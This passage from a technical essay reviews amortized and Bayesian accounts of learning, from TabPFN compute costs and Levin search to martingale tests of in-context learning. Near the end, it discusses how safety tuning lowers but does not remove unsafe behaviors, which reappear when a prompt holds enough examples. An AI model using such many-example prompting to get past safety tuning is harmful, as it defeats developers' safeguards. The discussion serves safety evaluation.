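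*TabICLv2* (2026) reports that training the model took 24.5 H100 GPU-days. The model's faster adaptation saves that much time after about 5,000 datasets of this size if the alternative is tuned LightGBM, 700 if it is tuned RealMLP, and 1.6 million if it is LightGBM with default settings. These figures are rough because they treat a second on an H100 as equal to a second on the benchmark's machines and leave out the experiments that preceded the final training run.

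If TabPFN-3.5 took ten times as much compute to train as TabICLv2, it would need about 50,000 datasets to break even with tuned LightGBM. That is a lot for one laboratory, but few for a model family with millions of downloads. It would never break even with default LightGBM, because it takes 2.27 seconds and default LightGBM takes 2.10, so the reason to prefer it over the default is accuracy.

Direct inference can also be faster on small problems. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares an earlier version, TabPFN-2.5, with a program that fits a Gaussian process to each dataset. The network took about 1.4 seconds on a GPU on every problem. The Gaussian process took 1.1 seconds on one problem with 100 examples and 5 to 10 seconds on another with fewer examples, because the second was harder to optimize. On the first problem, the network was slower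 on each run, so repeated use would never make up for the time spent training it.

Which method takes less computation also depends on the number of predictions. A fitted tree model can predict a new row almost immediately, while TabPFN has to process the whole training table or a stored summary of it. *Beyond Foundation Models* (Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko, 2026) reports that a tuned version of LightGBM took 4.4 milliseconds to predict a single row. TabPFN-3, which had a slightly lower rating, took between 243 and 3,308 milliseconds, depending on what it kept in memory. If tuning LightGBM took seven minutes, its faster predictions would make up for that time after 130 to 1,800 separate queries. A hospital that fits one model and uses it all year could save computation with trees, while a researcher who analyzes a new table every day could save it with TabPFN.

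Training is also getting faster, which changes the other side of the formula. In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter (2026) invited people to speed up the training of a very small TabPFN-style network. The time to reach a fixed accuracy on one GPU fell from 74 minutes to 55 seconds, reducing the number of tasks needed to break even by a factor of 81.

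### Search through programs

TabPFN does the same amount of computation for a table regardless of how many explanations still fit the data, so its speed isn't evidence that it skips hypotheses. A program can literally save search only if it searches through candidates, and the clearest example is a method Leonid Levin published in 1973.

Levin search looks for a program that solves a given problem when a solution is easy to check. It runs all programs in parallel but gives each one a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. In round i, a program of ℓ bits runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, and the next round doubles everyone's allowance. If the right program has ℓ bits and takes t steps to run and check, the search finds it within about

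t × 2^ℓ

steps, up to a factor of four. For t = 1,000 and a program of 20 bits, that is about a billion steps. If a learner has found a code in which the same program takes only 12 bits, it is about 4 million. The saving is a factor of 2⁸, or 256, and it comes entirely from trying fewer wrong programs first.

Solomonoff built a learning system on this idea in *A System for Incremental Learning Based on Algorithmic Probability* (1989). The system receives problems in order of difficulty, solves each with Levin search, and then revises the probabilities of its instructions so that pieces of earlier solutions take fewer bits to reuse. Suppose a 15-bit routine solves an early problem and the system gives it a 4-bit name. A later solution that uses the routine twice and needs 5 more bits then shrinks from 35 bits to 13, which makes it about 4 million times faster to find. A teacher has to order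 the problems so that each step is small enough to search. Solomonoff measured the difficulty of a step as the solution's running time divided by its current probability.

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004) implemented a similar system. It stores every program that works and lets new programs call, copy or modify the stored ones. In the main experiment, the system first learned to print n ones followed by n twos, for any n. Then it had to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, for any number of disks up to 30. Its solution began by raising the probability of instructions from the earlier program, which Schmidhuber estimated made the search roughly a thousand times faster. The whole run took about four days. Without the easier task, the puzzle alone might have taken years, so the training saved more time than it took after only one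 further problem. Training can do this so quickly only when the search would otherwise be very long and the earlier task is well chosen.

A neural network can also learn which programs to try first. *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) trained one to predict which functions a program contains from five examples of its inputs and outputs, then used the predictions to guide an ordinary search. On programs of three instructions, depth-first search became 3 to 15 times faster and another form of enumeration 31 to 62 times faster, depending on what fraction of the test problems the search had to solve. The gains were smaller when that fraction was larger, because it included harder problems, for which the predictions were less useful. The searches without the network already tried common functions first, so the comparison was demanding.

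### Reordering the search or excluding parts of it

DeepCoder's predictions only change the order of the search. If the functions it ranks as most likely don't yield a solution, the search adds the next most likely one and continues. A wrong prediction therefore slows the search but doesn't rule out the right program.

Levin search makes this difference easy to calculate. Shortening some programs' codes has to lengthen others, because the programs' shares of running time can't add up to more than the whole. If a learned code lengthens a program from 20 to 30 bits, the search takes 1,024 times as long to find it, and if the code can't express the program at all, the search never finds it. A learner can avoid both outcomes by giving half its time to the learned code and half to the original one. The search then finds a program shortened from 20 bits to 12 only 128 times faster, instead of 256,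 but no program takes more than twice as long to find as it did before learning. Schmidhuber's system has a similar safeguard, spending half its time on extensions of its latest successful program and half on fresh programs.

Exclusion is riskier but can save more work. Chistyakov and colleagues studied it in the search for good hyperparameters, the settings a user chooses before fitting a model. They tried 4,000 combinations of settings on each of 4,000 synthetic datasets and kept the 200 that did best as a group. On TabArena, choosing among those 200 gave better models on average than random search did with twenty times as many. The extra candidates did not help random search because, with so many, some looked good on the validation data by luck.

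This selection took 16 million model fits for each type of model. It saves 3,800 fits on every new dataset compared with trying 4,000, so it reduces total compute only after about 4,200 datasets, if all fits take the same amount of compute. But the excluded settings are no longer available for datasets where they would work better. On BeyondArena, a more varied benchmark, the selected settings helped every type of model on average, but for some types they did worse than random ones on certain groups of datasets. This happened most often where the test data came from a later period or from a group, such as a new hospital, that was missing from the data used for fitting. The synthetic datasets used for the selection were split randomly, so they provided no evidence about such cases.

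### What a single pass loses

Amortization also reduces accuracy, because a network of fixed size has to produce its answer in one pass. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for TabPFN's synthetic prior, so there is no direct measurement of its amortization gap, but the effect of column order provides indirect evidence. If the prior treats all columns alike, an exact Bayesian forecast does not depend on their order, and averaging forecasts over several orders would change nothing. Prior Labs does average them, and TabPFN-3.5-Fast, a smaller version, scores 1703 with one ordering and 1780 with four, although the uncertainty ranges of the two ratings overlap. A gain of 77 points corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons, and it takes nearly three times as much computation.

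The difficulty grows with the size of the dataset. Above 128,000 rows, doubling the number of rows quadruples the running time of TabPFN-3.5. An ordinary network trained on a single dataset can process it in small batches. On BeyondArena, tuned neural networks of this kind still beat TabPFN-3.5 on large datasets and on those with grouped test data or test data from a later period. Among datasets of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best rivals even on these two kinds of test data, so size probably explains part of its disadvantage. It is unclear from the results how much of the rest comes from the limits of a single pass and how much from a synthetic prior that fits large real datasets badly.

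### Refining an answer in steps

Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, propose a middle course between a single pass and a full search. Their network reads a batch of up to 100 examples, produces an answer, and then receives that answer along with another batch and improves it. Training rewards each step for its immediate improvement only, so the network doesn't have to learn the whole sequence of steps at once. In one version, the network directly refines its prediction for a particular query:

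| Task | Error after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear regression with 100 coefficients | 14.8 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| handwritten digits | 24.9% | 12.4% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | 43.0% | 13.3% | 12.3% |
| clothing, after training on digits | 31.9% | 26.1% | 24.2% |

Most of the improvement comes in the first five steps. The method also reduces the computation needed for attention. Ten batches of 100 examples require about 100,000 comparisons between examples, whereas one batch of 1,000 requires a million.

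However, every step also brings new data, so the table does not show that repeated computation alone improves the answer. After one step, a network has seen at most 100 examples, which is barely enough to determine 100 coefficients even without noise. After ten steps, it may have seen 1,000. The extra data should reduce errors whether or not the network refines its answer. A test of refinement would hold the examples fixed and vary only the number of steps.

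Mittal and colleagues' other results are mixed, although they describe the improvement as consistent. In a second version, the network outputs the weights of a linear classifier, and the classifier's error on ImageNet stayed above 83% however many steps the network took. In a third, the network compresses the dataset into a short summary. When this version used both the examples and the gradients of the loss, its error on handwritten digits fell from 72.5% after one step to 67.1% after five, then rose to 75.1% after ten. The network was trained to make each step improve the answer immediately, which doesn't guarantee a good answer after many steps.

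### Chess without search

Chess is a direct test of how much search a forward pass can replace, because strong programs normally examine huge numbers of future positions. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the Stockfish engine to evaluate about 15 billion moves from 10 million human games. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these evaluations. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move in a single forward pass and picks the best, without searching through the opponent's replies.

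The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved about 93% of a set of chess puzzles. Much of what search provides can therefore be compressed into a fixed computation, but the compression here was incomplete. Stockfish solved about 99% of the puzzles and rated about 400 points higher in the researchers' own tournament, even though it had only 50 milliseconds for each move it evaluated. The network also tended to play aimlessly in won positions, where many moves look equally good, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves when all of them were almost certain to win.

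This is a poor way to save computation. Evaluating 15 billion moves at 50 milliseconds each takes about 24 years on one processor. Even if training and running the network took no computation, it would have to replace 15 billion Stockfish evaluations to make up for that, and its evaluations would be worse. The experiment is evidence about what a forward pass can hold. It doesn't support the idea that the network skips search branches it has learned to rule out, because the network could produce these results without representing such branches at all.

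### Fast adaptation in a simulated world

In some settings, observations are the scarce resource. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agent Team, DeepMind, 2023) describes an agent trained for such a setting. Each task takes place in a simulated three-dimensional world with its own rules, which the agent may have to discover by experiment. For example, two objects might turn into a third when they touch. The agent gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, while its weights stay fixed. On new tasks, it experimented in the early attempts and used what it had learned in the later ones. It improved within a few minutes, about as quickly as human players.

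The agent needed a vast amount of training to do this, with tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. Agents trained on a pool of 200 million did worse on new tasks, which fits the earlier finding that diverse training tasks help networks generalize.

The break-even formula applies to experience as well as computation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent trains for 100 billion steps and then learns each new task in 10,000 steps, while an agent that starts from scratch needs 100 million steps per task. After about 1,000 tasks, the two agents would have used the same total number of steps, including training. In principle, an exact Bayesian planner with the same prior over rules would need no more attempts than the best possible trained agent. But it would have to weigh every possible set of rules against every possible sequence of actions, which is far beyond any computer. The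 better prior and the reduced computation are therefore separate advantages, but the prior is usable only with amortization.

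## Applying the tests to large language models

The tests on small networks depended on a known prior, an exact posterior and a list of the training tasks. Nobody has any of these for a large language model. If the model's forecast differs from a Bayesian calculation, the calculation may have used the wrong prior. A useful test therefore has to use a property that all Bayesian predictors share, whatever their prior.

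### Inferring the concept behind a prompt

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) is an early and influential Bayesian account of language models. It treats pretraining text as a mixture of hidden Markov models. Each document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which sets the probabilities of moving from one hidden state to the next. To predict the text well, a network has to infer the concept from the preceding text. It can then do the same with a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was". If the network infers that the examples come from biographies, "Polish" is the likely continuation.

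The difficulty is that prompts look unlike pretraining text. A biography goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, whereas the prompt jumps from "German" to another person's name. Such a jump is improbable under every concept, and it may be least improbable under a wrong one. Xie and colleagues prove that the network still finds the right concept, given enough examples, if for every other concept θ

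Σ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim,

where θ* is the prompt's concept and the sum runs over the tokens of one example. The left side is the average evidence that an example gives against θ. The right side limits how far the unnatural starts and joins can mislead the network.

Suppose each example gives 3 bits of evidence for the right concept and each join can offset at most 2 bits of it. A typical example then at least doubles the odds, and 20 of them raise the odds by a factor of at least a million. If each join could offset 4 bits, the theorem would guarantee nothing, however many examples the prompt contained, because every example adds another join. Longer examples would help because they add evidence without adding joins.

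This is in-context exclusion applied to text, but the proof assumes that the prompt's concept was among the pretraining concepts and that the network fits the pretraining distribution exactly. In experiments on a small synthetic dataset, Xie and colleagues found that larger networks learned better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. Prompts are so improbable under the pretraining distribution that the loss is a poor predictor of how a network will respond to them.

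### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) tested 12 models, including GPT-3, on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy. This is hard to explain if examples rule tasks out, since random labels often contradict the task that the model goes on to perform.

A Bayesian account can accommodate the result because the inputs and the format are also evidence. Film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" suggest that the task is sentiment classification, even when some labels are wrong. But a learner should also consider that the labels might be random. Suppose it expects sentiment labels to be right 90% of the time and starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against random labels. After 16 random labels, 8 of which are right, the odds are about 3.5 to 1 in favor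 of random labels. The probability it assigns to the next review's correct label falls from 90% to 59%. The correct label is still more probable, so the learner's accuracy does not change.

Accuracy therefore cannot show whether a model takes the labels into account. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth examined the predicted probabilities in 2023 and found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, also from 2023, Wei and colleagues reported that small models mostly ignored systematically reversed labels, while large ones followed them. Indifference to labels was thus partly a feature of smaller models. A Bayesian account can describe both kinds of model by giving them different prior weights on reversed labels, so experiments with labels do little to test it.

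### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test that hardly depends on the prior. It applies to exchangeable data, in which every order of the same observations is equally probable. Tosses of a single coin are an example. Given the first 50 tosses, the forecast for toss 51 must equal the forecast for toss 100, because swapping the two tosses makes no difference. In general,

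P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | first n observations) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | first n observations)

for every k. This is the martingale property. It implies that a model cannot change its forecast, on average, by reading data that it made up itself.

After three heads in four tosses, a learner with a uniform prior forecasts heads with a probability of 2/3. If it invents a fifth toss by sampling from that forecast, heads (probability 2/3) raises the next forecast to 5/7, and tails (probability 1/3) lowers it to 4/7. The average forecast is still 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3. A model that forecast 80% after an invented heads and 50% after an invented tails would average 70%, so it would have grown more confident without any new information.

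A theorem by Bruno de Finetti connects exchangeability to Bayes' rule. Under mild conditions, a predictor treats an indefinitely long series as exchangeable exactly when it forecasts like a Bayesian who regards the observations as independent draws from one unknown process. A predictor without the martingale property cannot be such a Bayesian, whatever its prior. Falck and colleagues illustrate the practical risk with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If researchers used a language model to fill in the missing results, the predicted outcome could depend on the order in which they filled them in.

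Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In the main experiments, they told the model in the prompt that the data were independent draws and listed 20, 50 or 100 of them. The model then continued the list 200 times. They compared the first half of the continuations with the second half and checked how later values depended on earlier ones. They also ran a reference Bayesian predictor through the same procedure to find the range of results to expect by chance.

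For coins, most models passed when the continuation was half as long as the data, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent when it was twice as long, and when it was ten times as long, the models still in the test drifted steadily towards 1. For numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5's continuations had a variance of 0.71, which is too low. The prompt gave the variance as 1, and a Bayesian's forecasts would vary at least that much because uncertainty about the mean adds to the noise. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on an invented medical task, in which a fever raised the chance of a disease from 30% to 70%. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

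The failures refute only the narrower claim that the model is a Bayesian predictor that assumes the data are exchangeable. Some lists of coin tosses in pretraining text are probably invented, and people who invent tosses tend to alternate between heads and tails too often. A Bayesian predictor trained on such text could reasonably treat the order as informative, despite what the prompt said. Falck and colleagues note that the predictor in Xie and colleagues' theory does not assume exchangeable examples either.

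Passing the test is weak evidence that a model follows Bayes' rule. Suppose a predictor moves its forecast halfway towards each new toss, counting heads as 100% and tails as 0%. From a 60% forecast of heads, it moves to 80% after heads and 30% after tails. Its expected next forecast is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60%, so it has the martingale property, but a toss has almost no effect on its forecast after seven more tosses. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which a network ignores the order of its context but lacks the martingale property.

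Falck and colleagues also measured whether a model's uncertainty about the coin shrinks at the Bayesian rate as the data accumulate, a check that would detect the forgetful predictor. The uncertainty shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, but came closer to that rate for the larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B.

### The gap between the optimum and a real model

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* replies that the theory predicts Bayesian behavior only at the optimum of training, so the violations reveal an approximation gap. This reply successfully defends the theorem, but it would fit any experimental result. The claim that an actual model is roughly Bayesian therefore can't be tested until someone specifies how large the gap may be or when it should shrink.

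In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that the order of examples affects a model's forecasts and give a way to measure how much this increases log loss. Suppose the exact forecast is 50%, and a model gives 60% for one order of the examples and 40% for another. Averaging the two forecasts would remove the error, but using either order alone adds 0.03 bits to the expected log loss. In general, the expected excess loss from a single order is the excess loss of the averaged forecast plus a non-negative term due to order.

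After 256 coin tosses, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts were 0.020 bits worse than the exact Bayesian forecasts, and Qwen2.5-14B's were 0.011 bits worse. (Chlon and colleagues first mixed each forecast with 1% of a uniform guess.) After that many tosses, an exact Bayesian predictor loses only about 0.003 bits more on the next toss than a predictor that knows the coin's bias. The 7B model's additional loss is about seven times that, so it makes much poorer use of a long record than the exact predictor does.

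Chlon and colleagues also found the forecasts closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies in the data, especially with few examples. Raw frequencies are a weak baseline, because they assign zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared.

The theory also suggests that the gap should be smaller in models closer to the minimum of their loss, and on tasks like those in training. It may grow when developers tune a model to follow instructions, because that tuning replaces plain text prediction with other goals. Some of the evidence fits these predictions. The two instruction-tuned models in the martingale test generally did worst, and training the small GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of coin tosses improved its results, though it still failed some checks. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable pretrained models, from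 five families, update more coherently.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The researchers shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each forecast. Shuffling hardly changed the forecasts in an experiment with independent trials, but it did change them in one where each question depended on the previous answer. A model that ignored the earlier trials would also produce the first result, but not the second.

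### Updating on coin tosses

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, used coin tosses to separate a bad prior from bad updating. Every model they tested favored heads before seeing any tosses. Telling models without instruction tuning that the coin was biased had little effect, and they still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Showing them the results of tosses worked better, and even three results made a clear difference.

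They then showed each model 100 tosses, the first 50 from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and the rest from one that lands heads 25% of the time. To describe the forecasts, they used the usual Bayesian counts of heads and tails but multiplied both by a factor γ before adding each new toss. With γ = 1, all tosses count equally. With a lower γ, older tosses count less, and in the long run the latest toss makes up a share 1 − γ of the estimate.

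| Model | γ without instruction tuning | Share of the latest toss | γ with instruction tuning | Share of the latest toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 12% | 0.47 | 53% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 51% | 0.31 | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 31% | 0.91 | 9% |

Gupta and colleagues call this Bayesian updating with a slight discount, but the discount is not slight if half of an estimate comes from a single toss. A Bayesian who suspects that the coin may change should discount old tosses, but a learner that discounts them this heavily could never find out the bias of a steady coin. Larger models did no better. In the Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion weights), the largest model mostly used the examples slightly worse than the smaller ones.

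Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven instruction-tuned models of 3 to 70 billion weights by revealing 100 coin tosses one at a time in a conversation. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished the coins better but often overshot, giving forecasts near 0% or 100% when the exact forecast was moderate. Some of the overshooting may have occurred because the models had to predict the next toss, and for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the best single answer is always heads.

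In another task, the models had to infer which of four types a film viewer belonged to and then predict the viewer's rating of a new film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the rating. An exact Bayesian predictor derives its rating prediction from its inference about the type, by averaging over the types.

Training can reduce such errors. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues found that models did not update properly on a user's choices in a recommendation task. When they fine-tuned the models to imitate the forecasts of an exact Bayesian predictor, updating improved on that task and on others the fine-tuning had not covered. The models evidently had a capacity for better updating that ordinary training had not brought out.

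### What a record of 64 tosses is worth

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measure how much evidence stands behind a forecast. A Bayesian with a uniform prior forecasts heads with a probability of 50% both after one heads in two tosses and after 20 in 40, but new tosses should move the first forecast much further. To measure this, they give a model old evidence, add m new tosses, and estimate how strongly its answer depends on the proportion of heads in each. The old evidence is then worth

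m × (effect of the old proportion) / (effect of the new proportion)

tosses. For an exact Bayesian with a uniform prior, 64 old tosses and 16 new ones have effects of 64/82 and 16/82, so the old evidence is worth 16 × 4 = 64 tosses. A stronger or weaker prior of the same kind changes both denominators equally and leaves the result at 64. The test therefore avoids the problem of the unknown prior.

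Li and colleagues presented the same 64 tosses as a written-out record or as a summary of the counts. Both should count as 64 tosses of evidence. In nine open models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, the record counted as between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary as between 9 and 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

The wording of the question also mattered. Li and colleagues asked for either the probability of heads on the next toss or the expected number of heads in the next hundred, which are equivalent questions for a fixed coin. In the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, the summary had the weight of 25 tosses under the first question and 9 under the second. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin might change could discount an old record, but would have trouble justifying such a large difference between the two questions.

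Researchers propose that the models keep no running count of the evidence and instead work out each answer afresh from the text. To support this, they copied Qwen3.8-27B's internal activity at the end of a 64-toss record into the same place in an 8-toss record. The short record still counted as only about 2 tosses of evidence, compared with 21 for the long one. In the small networks trained on hidden Markov models, by contrast, researchers could read the accumulated evidence from the activity at a single position.

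The errors nearly disappeared when three of the open models reasoned in writing before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses came as a summary or as a record. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64, though Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the record's weight. Near-exact updating in a current model may therefore come from explicit arithmetic rather than from an inference that training has compressed into a single pass.

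### Looking for a posterior in production models

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for the internal patterns they had found in their small networks in production models. They examined nine models from six families, including Pythia, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. In the last layer, they recorded the value vectors, which carry the information that attention passes on, and found the axis along which these vectors varied most. Position along this axis correlated with the entropy of the model's next forecast, but the correlation was as low as 0.14 for some models and prompts.

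Such an axis is weak evidence of a posterior. The last layer feeds directly into the forecast, so any network that is more certain on some prompts than on others has to represent that difference there, whether or not it follows Bayes' rule. Some figures also conflict. For Pythia-410M on mixed prompts, the paper attributes 80% of the variation to the main axis in one section and 12% to 25% in another.

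A better test used prompts with up to eight words labeled "positive" or "negative", for which the exact posterior can be calculated. In four models, position on the axis correlated with the exact entropy at roughly 0.65 to 0.80. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses the keys and values used by attention, the correlation was 0.03.

When Agarwal and colleagues shuffled the labels among the words, the movement along the axis largely disappeared. They take this as confirmation, arguing that shuffled labels carry no evidence. But the posterior in their formula depends only on the number of labels of each kind, which shuffling does not change, so a model that followed it would have moved along the axis as before. The result suggests that the models respond to whether the labels suit the words, which is sensible but differs from the calculation the study compares them with.

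In the most informative experiment, Agarwal and colleagues removed the axis from five layers of Pythia-410M at once. The axis's correlation with the entropy of the forecast fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the accuracy of the model's uncertainty changed by less than 1%. They conclude that the axis reflects the inference but does not carry it out.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A model can receive a new fact in its prompt or through fine-tuning, which adjusts its weights. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues compared the two methods using the same invented facts. They tested whether models could reverse a stated relation or draw a simple conclusion from several statements. Overall, models generalized more flexibly from facts in the prompt, although fine-tuned models could make some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge.

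*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* considers this difference between prompting and fine-tuning consistent with amortized inference. When a fact is in the prompt, the model applies everything it has learned about using evidence, whereas fine-tuning changes the prior itself and may overfit to a narrow set of examples. But for an ideal Bayesian, a fact would have the same consequences whether it came from the prompt or from fine-tuning. The difference therefore shows that fine-tuning does not work like Bayesian updating, and that finding is compatible with many accounts of how the model processes the prompt.

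### Compressing images and sound

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) used the link between log loss and compression to test Chinchilla 70B, a model trained primarily on text. Chinchilla compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the standard format PNG, and speech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the standard format FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model, which is far larger than the files.

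The photographs and recordings shrank, so training did not exclude everything except text from the model's prior. The learned prior is broad in some sense, but the model need not have had any hypotheses about photographs or speech. Neighboring pixels and successive sound samples tend to be similar, so a general ability to find repetition and gradual change in a sequence would alone save a lot of space. Training on text does not always produce even this much breadth. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues found in 2024 that much smaller transformers compressed the kinds of data they were trained on well, but generally did poorly on kinds they had never seen.

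## Predicting what a trained model will do

If a trained network is roughly Bayesian, an observer who knows its prior and its input should be able to predict its output. Making the prediction takes five steps. A researcher can do all of them exactly for coins and two-bit rules, but each step involves some guesswork for a large language model.

| Step | What researchers can measure today | What they have to guess |
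|---|---|---|
| List the behaviors that fit the training data | every rule in a small, known family | which behaviors belong on the list for a language model |
| Estimate the prior weight of each | task frequencies in a designed training set, or weights fitted to a model's responses | the weight of a behavior that no test has yet brought out |
| Update the weights on the context | how much each example shifts the forecast | whether longer or different contexts have the same effect |
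| Average the forecasts | the probabilities that one model gives | whether another training run would give the same ones |
| Check that the situation lies inside the prior's support | persistent failure on omitted tasks, compared with a control network | what counts as a familiar task when nobody has a list of the tasks |

Even without the last step, the procedure produces a forecast, but outside the support that forecast may be wrong about a real network. For example, Zhu and colleagues tested a transformer on unfamiliar averages, and it did better than was possible under its training prior.

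### Two rules that fit the same training data

Suppose a network has to learn a rule on two bits, and the only candidates are "first bit" and "second bit". Its training data contain only the inputs 00, with label 0, and 11, with label 1. Both rules fit all the data, and more copies of the same two cases would not distinguish them. They disagree on the input 10, where "first bit" gives 1 and "second bit" gives 0.

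If the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favor of "first bit", they are still 9 to 1 after training, so the Bayesian average gives label 1 a probability of 90%. Both answers remain possible after elimination, and the forecaster uses the prior to judge which one to expect.

A single trained network may not give this average. Gradient descent can settle on weights that implement one of the rules and give its answer a probability of 99.9%. The training loss can't prevent this, because the input 10 never occurs in training. If "first bit" is right nine times in ten, a network that implements it this way will have an average loss of 1.0 bits on the new input, compared with 0.47 for the Bayesian average.

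The figure of 90% can therefore describe one network that answers "first bit" 90% of the time or a population of networks in which nine out of ten always do. The difference matters to a safety tester. Suppose "second bit" stands for some harmful behavior in reply to a certain kind of request, which the tester must first think of. If every network shows the behavior in 10% of its replies to such requests, 20 of them will reveal it with a probability of 88%. If one network in ten always shows it, a single request will expose that network, but a clean result is only weak evidence about the next training run.

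The odds of 9 to 1 must come from something other than the two training cases, possibly earlier tasks or a preference built into the architecture and training procedure. Researchers can estimate such a preference in small networks by repeating the training from different random starting weights. If 90 out of 100 runs produced "first bit", the estimate would be 90%, give or take about six percentage points. Developers usually train a large model only once, so they can't estimate its preference this way.

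If the network can still learn from its input, an easier way to measure the prior is to count the examples needed to change a forecast. With 10% label noise, one example that labels 10 as 0 brings odds of 9 to 1 to even, whereas odds of 999 to 1 take four such examples to overturn.

### Forecasting learning curves

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, applied this idea to language models. They derived a formula for the probability that a model gives to a demonstrated behavior after n examples of it:

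(P₁^(Kn+1) ρ₁ + P₂^(Kn+1) ρ₂) / (P₁^(Kn) ρ₁ + P₂^(Kn) ρ₂).

Here ρ₁ is the prior weight of the demonstrated behavior and ρ₂ is the weight of the alternatives. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities they assign to one more example, and K adjusts for how much evidence an example carries.

Suppose the behavior starts with a weight of 0.1, P₁ is 0.9, P₂ is 0.3 and K is 1. Each example then triples the odds. The forecast is 36% with no examples, then 45%, 60%, 75% and 84%. The curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off near 90%.

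They first tested the formula on small transformers trained on an equal mixture of five hidden Markov models, a dataset based on the work of Xie and colleagues. When they fitted the whole curve, the Bayesian formula did slightly worse than a logistic curve. In a more useful test, they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest. The typical error was 4.9% of the average probability for the Bayesian formula, 6.2% for a simple power law and 8.1% for the logistic curve. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, consistent with the equal mixture in the training data.

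On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the advantage disappeared. Four formulas fitted the curves about equally well, with average errors of 16% to 17%, and most differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

The fitted curves give some evidence about how thoroughly training can remove a behavior. Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version tuned to follow instructions. Tuning had lowered the fitted prior on unsafe behaviors, but the model still showed them when the prompt contained enough examples. In the example above, cutting the prior odds from 1 in 9 to 1 in 9,000 would raise the number of examples needed to reach even odds only from two to about eight. If tuning had excluded the behavior, no number of examples would have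 been enough, so a developer who treated the lower prior as exclusion would overestimate the model's safety.

### Combining examples with steering

Examples are one way to shift a model's behavior. Another is activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. They usually find the vector by averaging the activity over two contrasting sets of prompts and taking the difference. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that both methods shift the odds of a behavior, and that their effects add up on a logarithmic scale:

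log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the strength of the steering, b is the starting log odds and N is the number of examples. The exponent discounts later examples, much as in the formula that Wurgaft and colleagues used to forecast which predictor a small network would follow.

The formula also says when the behavior should become more likely than not:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

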